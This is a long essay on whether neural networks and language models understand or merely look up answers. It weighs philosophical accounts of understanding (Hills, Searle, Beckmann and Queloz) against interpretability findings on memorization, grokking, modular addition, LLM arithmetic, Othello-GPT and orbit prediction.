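1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*
2. explain why *p* in their own words
3. conclude that *p* from the information that *q*
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason
5. give *q* as the reason when told that *p*
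6. give the right reason for a similar fact

One reason 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7 is that 7 rows of 8 dots become 8 rows of 7 when you turn the page sideways, which doesn't change the number of dots. Someone who understands this can also see why 2 × 3 × 4 gives the same result in any order, by turning a block of small cubes. Both multiplication boxes confirm that the two products are equal, but neither can give the reason. So on Hills's account, neither understands why they are equal, although one of them follows a rule.

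This account sets a strict standard. A good cook may know how to rescue a sauce without being able to say why the method works. Hills can reply that the cook understands *how* to rescue the sauce but not *why* the method works. This reply is plausible, but it means her account doesn't explain what it is to understand a sentence or a recipe.

A table of conversations creates more trouble for this account, because the programmers can include explanations. If a judge asks Block's machine why 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7, it can answer with the dots. If the judge asks about 2 × 3 × 4, it has an entry for the cubes. For the length of the test, the machine seems to have all six abilities. To deny this, we have to say that *concluding* something means more than producing the right sentence after the reason. The conclusion has to depend on the reason inside the system. The machine's remark about the cubes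 doesn't depend on its remark about the dots, since the programmers could have put nonsense in one entry and left the other unchanged.

If "concluding" only means saying the right thing, the explanation account has the same implications for lookup tables as the behavioural one. If it means inferring, two systems that give the same explanations can differ in understanding, and the account needs something like Evans's common causes. Inferring is the more natural reading, because Hills is describing someone who works things out.

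Deutsch's test for explanations leads to a similar conclusion. Smithers quotes his remark that a good explanation is hard to vary while still explaining what it purports to explain. A strict table is easy to vary because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged, whereas in a system that infers, changing one reason affects every conclusion drawn from it. A rule is therefore a better candidate for understanding than a table, though a rule that only predicts does not explain anything.

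### Searle's room

John Searle introduced the Chinese room in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He also receives questions in English, a detail many retellings leave out, and answers those because he understands them. From outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he knows what "hamburger" means, while the Chinese characters are just shapes to him.

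On Searle's account, a system understands a language only if the words mean something to the system itself. A program responds to the shapes of symbols, and he argues that no amount of processing those shapes will give it their meanings. The book in his Chinese room is such a program. It could be a complete table of replies or a set of rules for analysing sentences and drawing inferences. The difference doesn't affect his argument, because the person in the room could follow either without knowing what the characters mean.

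Some of Searle's critics suggested a program that simulates, neuron by neuron, the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to one in the speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle finds no understanding in the man, the pipes or both together. The pipes have the same causal organization as the brain, so they should satisfy Evans if the brain's organization does, but Searle says that something is still missing.

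Searle denied that anything could understand just by running a program. He thought that brains are machines and that they understand because of what they are made of and what that material can cause. Egan therefore overstates Searle's claim by presenting him as arguing that no machine could understand language.

Egan replies that the whole room understands. Searle would again answer that he could memorize the book, and Levesque's doubts about that answer would still apply. The pipes example shows another weakness in Searle's argument. We may fail to find understanding in the pipes because there is none, or because we don't know what it would look like. A visitor who walked around inside a real brain wouldn't find it either. Searle's only reason for being sure that brains understand is that he has one, and he doesn't explain which biological property supplies the meaning. The contrast between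 his English and his Chinese shows that he can follow the program without understanding Chinese, but something else in the room might still understand it.

Some philosophers think meaning comes from a history of selection. The heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at that function. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is selection in this sense. If training has kept an internal state because it helps a model deal with the Golden Gate Bridge, then the state's function is to represent the bridge, and activating it for something else is an error. This would answer Searle without appealing to biology. But training could also have kept a stored answer because it was useful, so on this view, as on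 Searle's, using a rule instead of a table doesn't by itself supply the meaning.

### Degrees of understanding in a language model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from an idea that many philosophers share, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism, and ask which mechanism a language model uses for a particular task rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

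On Beckmann and Queloz's account, conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can be presented. A model may encounter the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" or as an orange bridge in California, in dozens of languages. To have the concept, the model needs one internal state that responds to all of these. The state must also respond most strongly to that bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general, and the model's answers must depend on this state. The last condition excludes states that merely accompany talk about the bridge.

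State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts. A model with this kind of understanding links its concept of Michael Jordan to its concept of basketball player, beyond learning that certain words often follow his name. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them all. The earlier network that multiplies by eight is a very simple example, while the network with twelve stored products has only the separate facts.

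This account includes both Evans's idea of a common cause, in the single state for the bridge, and Wilkenfeld's idea of compression, in the compact mechanism. It also leaves room for lookup, because nobody can derive from general principles that Jordan played basketball, so a model has to store it. The important difference is how the model finds the fact. Block's machine needs a separate entry for every conversation in which Jordan comes up, whereas a model with state-of-the-world understanding can store the fact once, in a lookup table indexed by concepts rather than strings of words, and reach it from any description of him.

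Beckmann and Queloz expect a model to use memorized phrases, shallow shortcuts and compact mechanisms side by side, even for the same task. Since a correct answer may come from any of these, it is safest to trust the model on new cases only where we know it is using the compact mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models understand as people do, and someone who agrees with Searle can accept their description of how models work and still deny that any of it is understanding. The three kinds of mechanism support attributing understanding to a model only if we already think, as Beckmann and Queloz do, that understanding is a matter of connections.

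### "It's just a table"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, criticize a very common argument that language models understand nothing. The sceptic describes how the model works and then says it is "just" that, as when Gary Marcus called such models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". But being one thing doesn't rule out being another. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is pigment in oil and also a great painting, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and also valuable.

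A more careful sceptic could add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. They also ask what "everything" includes. If it includes understanding our questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion that the model doesn't understand.

The demand for proof is fair, but the sceptic can avoid the dilemma by describing what the model does in neutral terms, for example that it produces text people accept as an answer. Both sides can then ask, without assuming the conclusion, whether prediction alone explains this or whether we also need to mention understanding.

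Their criticism also works less well against "just a table" than against "just autocomplete". A painting consists of pigment, so calling it pigment doesn't rule out calling it a masterpiece. But a strict table and a rule for calculating are competing explanations of how a system gets from input to output. If a model's answers all came from a strict table, it didn't calculate them, just as a student who copied the answers didn't work them out. Someone who holds a structural account could then reasonably conclude that the model lacks understanding. The sceptic still needs evidence that the system is a strict table, because a system can be a table in a looser sense and still use a rule.

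Smithers describes the machinery in more detail than most sceptics. He explains how a program builds tokens from common sequences of characters, first joining "t" and "h", then adding "e", with no regard for what the words mean. He asks how meaning could get into such units. But he also says that letters stand for sounds and carry no meaning, and people write meaningful books with them. So we can't infer from meaningless tokens that a model has no grasp of meaning. Whether it does depends on what the later stages of the model do with the tokens.

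Cappelen and Dever also deny that odd mistakes show the absence of a mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. We can still learn about the procedure from mistakes, as with the child's wrong digit sum. Cappelen and Dever's own argument begins from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. We would make the same observations about Block's machine, so anyone who thinks that machine understands nothing will want to know more about ChatGPT before accepting them.

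The accounts give these verdicts on a table and a rule with the same outputs:

| Account | What understanding requires | Does the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Appropriate responses | No, both understand if their responses are appropriate |
| Structural | Common causes for related answers | Yes, even on a finite domain |
| Compression | Much useful information from a short representation | Yes, if one is shorter than the other |
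| Explanation | Working out and giving reasons | Yes, if the rule draws inferences, but a rule that only predicts also fails |
| Meaning (Searle) | Words that mean something to the system | No, neither understands just by running its program |
| Graded (Beckmann and Queloz) | Mechanisms that connect appearances, facts or principles | Yes, but the answer can vary from task to task |

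## What trained networks have been found to compute

The evidence that networks can act as tables comes mainly from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained an ordinary image network on the relabelled photographs, with the same settings as for the original labels.

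| Labels | Correct on training photographs | Correct on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network learned all 50,000 random labels, although there was no pattern to find, and on new photographs it did no better than guessing. Another network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, and others learned labels for images of pure noise.

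The network had more than enough parameters to store the labels. A random choice among ten categories takes about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The network had 1.65 million parameters, so it needed to store an average of only a tenth of a bit in each.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network can store any labels for *n* photographs with *d* pixel values each. The network multiplies a photograph's pixel values by *d* numbers and adds up the results, with the numbers chosen so that no two photographs get the same total. Each photograph has a unit that is zero until just below that photograph's total and rises from there. The slopes of the units are set one at a time, from the lowest total to the highest, to get each photograph's label right. A later unit can't spoil an earlier label because it is still zero at that point. This takes *d* multipliers,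 *n* starting points and *n* slopes, or 2*n* + *d* parameters, which is about 103,000 for CIFAR10.

The same network with the same settings classified 86 per cent of new photographs correctly when it was trained on true labels, so whether it became a lookup table depended on the training data.

These networks can fit almost anything and still generalize. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, the results also rule out a standard account of generalization, that a learner generalizes because it can only choose among simple functions. Something other than limited capacity must lead the networks to good functions.

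A network can also memorize and generalize at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still learned every training label, and their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. Even a network trained only on random labels learns something about the images. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), such training can help a network learn true labels for other photographs later, though it can also hinder it.

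### Late generalization in modular arithmetic

Nobody can write down the rule for recognizing a frog, so it is hard to say whether an image network has found it. We do know what a rule would look like in arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again.

The main example was modular division. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. The network was trained on half of the equations, with a separate symbol for each number, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11.

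A network trained on half of a set of equations got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did barely better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it was close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues call this late jump "grokking".

The network had about 400,000 parameters, easily enough to store all 9,312 answers. But its training examples left out half of those answers, so a strict table of the examples can't explain how it got the missing ones right. A smoothed table needs a measure of how close each example is to a new one, and because the symbols were arbitrary, the network would first have to learn that measure.

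Networks do not learn every short rule this way. The networks trained on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 never generalized in the time allowed, even when the training examples covered 95 per cent of the table. Power and colleagues conclude that these networks just memorized the examples.

The long delay matters less than it first appeared to. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced similar delays with images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay in arithmetic. So a network can learn a rule without first spending a long time acting as a lookup table.

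### Addition with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind computes. They trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get almost all the other pairs right.

Imagine a clock with 113 hours. To add *b* to *a*, you start at *a* and turn the hand forward by *b* hours. The network uses five such clocks that run at different speeds. On the clock with speed *k*, each hour turns the hand through the angle *w* = 2π*k*/113, so the number *a* is at the angle *wa*. For each clock, the network does the following:

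1. It looks up the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*, which give the positions of the two numbers on the clock face.
2. It combines them using identities from school trigonometry. For example, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This is 1 when *c* is correct.

It then adds up the results from all five clocks and picks the answer with the highest total.

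One clock could identify the right answer, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. The slowest clock Nanda and colleagues found has a speed of 14. On it, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The other four clocks have speeds of 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

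The first step is itself a lookup in a table, with one entry for each of the 113 numbers. The network then calculates with these entries, as school addition does with the sums of single digits, so it doesn't need an entry for each of the 12,769 pairs.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula based on waves of a single speed. Replacing these units with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged and increased the network's error measure by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five speeds from the outputs made the network much worse, but keeping only those five made it slightly better. The network did worse than guessing when the researchers blocked the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines.

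They also tracked the network's change from a lookup table to a rule. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its examples and did not use the five waves. From then until about 9,400 passes, removing the waves hurt its answers on the training pairs more and more. The rule was therefore already forming alongside the table, although accuracy on new pairs was still poor. That accuracy improved suddenly only when the network lost its memorized answers.

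Weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking all the parameters, removed the stored answers. The waves do the same job with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours the waves. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalized without weight decay or some similar pressure. Weight decay can't be the only such pressure, though, because Power and colleagues didn't use it in their division example.

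A network that hadn't finished changing contained both a table and a rule, and the two gave the same outputs on the training pairs, so the question of which one it was would have had no simple answer.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also work by adding on clocks. Researchers had earlier analyzed multiplication in the same way as addition, with the numbers arranged by size, and found waves of every speed, so the method seemed less intelligible. But multiplication can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, only a few speeds remained, as expected if the network adds exponents on clocks.

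### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of transformer that learned to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they held the attention mechanism constant. Attention normally determines how much each part of the input counts, and it can also multiply inputs together. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used the circles differently.

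According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard network uses a method they call the clock. It turns a hand around the rim, as Nanda and colleagues described. The other network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle.

A clock face shows how that helps. The points halfway between 12 and 1, between 10 and 3, and between 5 and 8 all lie on the line from 12:30 to 6:30, and each pair adds up to 1 o'clock. Pairs that add up to 2 o'clock have their halfway points on the line from 1 to 7. The network therefore only has to compute which line is closest to the halfway point. These lines divide the face into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call the method the pizza.

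The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, so it doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited the network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent.

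The two methods also score possible answers differently. In the clock, the score of an answer *c* is cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The pizza multiplies this by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so the gap between the top answer and the rest is wider when the two numbers are close together on the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

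This is a natural example of one function with two rules only if we count just the answer each network picks as its output. If the output also includes the scores, the networks compute different functions.

Later researchers have disputed that there are two rules. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and studied all the units with the same speed together. In both networks, the first-layer activity of these units formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza, and not just the rim expected from the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

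*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had already argued for a common method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each clock similarly narrows the answer to a few candidates, and only one candidate fits all of them.

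The two networks still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues designed a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the distance between the two inputs has no effect on the scores. One network got 0.17 and the other 0.85. There is no agreed test of when two procedures are the same, so whether the networks use two rules or two versions of one rule is partly a matter of definition.

The dispute does not overturn the main finding. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust result across many studies. On every account in the dispute, these networks calculate sums that were not in their training data.

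### How language models add

A language model learns to add from ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an imitation of the model from units that are easier to interpret, followed the units that contributed to the answer, and checked important steps by changing activity inside the original model.

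Researchers found that a trained network adds two numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum at around 92. The other handles only the last digits. It has a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens, but they found no such steps. The model presumably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and separately learned how to add. People can also be wrong about how they do mental arithmetic, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model has no method, only that we can't find out the method by asking.

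The last-digit path is a lookup table with only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, and each entry is used for every sum with those endings. The unit for 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts, such as when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. Evans looked for this kind of common cause in a speaker who knows words and not just sentences.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied several open models, including versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. They found that a small share of the models' units did most of the arithmetic and that each unit followed a crude rule of thumb. One unit might raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, and another might do the same for answers that leave a certain remainder when divided by 10. The model outputs a number when enough units raise its probability, so no single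 unit produces the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and say that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a more orderly description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix shows how large it is, and its position around the helix repeats, for example every 10 steps. To add two numbers, the models combine the numbers' helices in much the same way as the clock combines angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the models' own representations with points on a fitted helix. They couldn't identify exactly how the models get from the two helices to the helix for the sum.

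The three studies agree more than their titles suggest:

| Study | Tracking the size of the sum | Tracking the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A path for rough estimates | A table of last digits |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Units that favour a range of answers | Units that favour a remainder |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The height of the helix | A wave that repeats every 10 |

They disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but it may be responding to one point of a wave that repeats every 10, as part of an orderly calculation. The multiplication networks also looked disorderly until someone rearranged the numbers, which is a reason not to rule this out. However, nobody has shown that every rule of thumb in these models fits into the helix.

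More recent work suggests that at least one model uses a general method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same decimal addition mechanism for months, weekdays and times of day. If so, to find the month six months after August, the model would add 6 to 8, get 14 and convert that to February. A model with a separate table for each kind of question would not need to compute 14.

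These findings don't establish how current models do long sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B are both from 2024, and the experiments mostly used numbers of two or three digits, for which a complete table would be small enough to store. Current models often write out their working before they answer, and some use a calculator, so a single pass through the network may perform only one step of the procedure. The networks trained on modular addition also show that fairly small changes in design can affect the details. The safest conclusion to apply to current models is that gradient descent can produce a method that nobody put in the training data. How often it does so in a large model is unclear. The Anthropic researchers estimated that their approach gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

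### Does a language model work by lookup?

Yetman argues that language models don't always work by looking things up, because some of their behaviour depends on internal representations. He uses "representation" in a demanding sense. An internal state represents something if:

1. it carries information about that thing
2. the system is able to use the information
3. using it allows the system to deal with that thing reliably, even when conditions change a little
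4. the state is one of the causes of this behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates with it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

Yetman's first example is Othello-GPT, which uses the same kind of network as a language model. Li and colleagues trained it on millions of games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves with no description of the board or the rules. When it continued a game, its moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. They then trained it again without a quarter of the possible games. When tested on games of all kinds, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, although many of the positions were new to it.

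In the second example, researchers gave a language model 60 pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers shuffled the pairs at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which gave each colour an unfamiliar code but kept the relations between colours the same, the figure was 36 per cent.

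Both results are hard to explain with a strict lookup table, but Yetman doesn't rely on behaviour alone. He imagines Maha, who has to take an unfamiliar route to pick up her children from school. She could get there by using a map, trying every street or always turning right, and we have to look at what goes on inside her head to find out which she did.

Researchers trained a small program to read the state of each square on an Othello board from the internal activity of Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves. When they altered the activity so that one piece seemed to belong to the other player, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network was using its record of the board to predict moves.

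Yetman's argument convincingly refutes the view that such systems *only* retrieve stored answers, and he accepts that language models sometimes do retrieve them. He is less convincing when he treats representation as the only serious alternative to lookup, because the units that Nikankin and colleagues describe are neither stored answers nor a general procedure. Yetman allows that rules of thumb may count as representations in surroundings where they work reliably. This is reasonable, but it weakens his conclusion, since a model could have representations in his sense and still depend on shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

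He also counts smoothed tables, such as the device that translated "kitty", as systems with representations, so someone who believes that language models are smoothed tables can accept everything he says.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Othello-GPT seems to have found the structure behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in general. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on about 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions, and for solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions.

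Newton explained such orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found different formulas for different samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One had a sine inside another sine. They conclude that the network relied on shortcuts that worked for predicting positions but not for answering other questions about the same planets.

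The network isn't a strict lookup table, because it predicted orbits that were not in its training data. Unsurprisingly, it could do this without Newton's law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and an astronomer can predict positions from an ellipse without considering forces. The network was trained only to predict positions, so its training did not particularly favor learning the law behind them.

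The test may also be unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun moves in almost the same way whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass, so nobody could work out this force from the planet's positions alone. This might explain why the network got the masses wrong, but not why it got the distance wrong, since the positions do show how the planet's acceleration changes with distance.

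Vafa and colleagues also gave force problems to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formulas that fitted their answers weren't Newton's law either, although the law is standard in physics textbooks. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better. But a model that can state a law won't necessarily use it when the problem doesn't mention it.

Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. This is consistent with the experiments in which altering a square changed the predictions, but it suggests that the network's record of the board is less complete, or less important for new tasks, than those experiments might lead us to think.

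### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks with almost identical outputs. Its examples come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. A small network generates each picture by taking the position of each point and giving its colour. Over many generations, visitors bred pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

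For each of these pictures, Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same image. The pictures looked the same, but changing a single parameter affected them differently. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, one parameter opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. That network also used much of the same computation for both sides of the face. Changing a parameter in the trained network usually smeared or bent the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face.

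Here a finite set of outputs does not determine the inner organization. Both networks give the right colour at each point without having a list of points and colours. By Evans's test, they differ in what breaks or changes together. Similarly, in Freeborn's landscape, moving a crater is easy with the formula and difficult with the network.

It is less clear that gradient descent is to blame. Visitors to Picbreeder bred its network from a long line of earlier pictures, keeping the variations that looked like something. A network in which one change moves a whole mouth produces more of these variations, so this selection favors it. Gradient descent trained the other network on a single picture of a skull with its mouth shut, which doesn't show that a mouth can open. A network trained on thousands of faces might have learned that.

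Results from three small networks are also weak evidence about large language models. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same internal disorder, and they suggest that this disorder could make them worse at creative work and at learning new things. The finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for many tasks counts against a general version of this hypothesis, though only for addition.

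### Does training find programs?

Some researchers think that deep learning succeeds because training searches for short programs that explain the data. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal learner that considers every program that fits its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out this search in full. These researchers propose that gradient descent often arrives at similar results, although it only makes small changes to parameters and never produces an explicit program.

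Any network is a procedure a computer can run, so this claim is substantial only if "program" means something narrower. Supporters usually mean a calculation made of small steps, each of which uses only a few pieces of information and applies to many inputs. Addition as taught in school fits this description, unlike a table with one entry for each complete problem.

The networks that add with waves are the best evidence for the proposal. They began with stored answers and ended with a compact procedure, even though both fitted the training data. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) provides similar evidence from a more realistic network, tracing how it recognizes cars in images. Its units for windows, wheels and car bodies combine simpler units for shapes and edges, and its car unit responds when these parts appear in the right places. The network uses the same edge detectors for many other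 objects.

But researchers could interpret the networks in these examples, perhaps because those networks are unusually orderly. If so, the examples are weak evidence about other networks. Supporters reply that failing to find a program doesn't show that there is none. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor running old video games. They learned very little about how it worked by recording from its transistors and switching them off one at a time, although the chip was certainly running programs. The multiplication networks are a smaller example of the same problem.

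That reply is fair, but it can be used to explain away any failure, so the proposal also has to account for cases where training missed a short program. The formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* is short, but Power and colleagues' networks did not learn it even when trained on nearly the whole table. Newton's law is shorter than any of the formulas that matched the orbit network. In the copying experiments described earlier, a small transformer could represent the correct rule, but training led it to a different one.

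A supporter can say that gradient descent prefers programs that are short *for a network*, and that a wave is easy for a network while a cube may not be. This is plausible, but then we can't tell which programs are short by looking at formulas on paper. Until someone measures length for networks and uses that measure to predict which rules a network will find, the proposal describes the successes better than it explains them. Random labels fit the proposal in any case, because no short program produces 50,000 random labels and the network has to store them.
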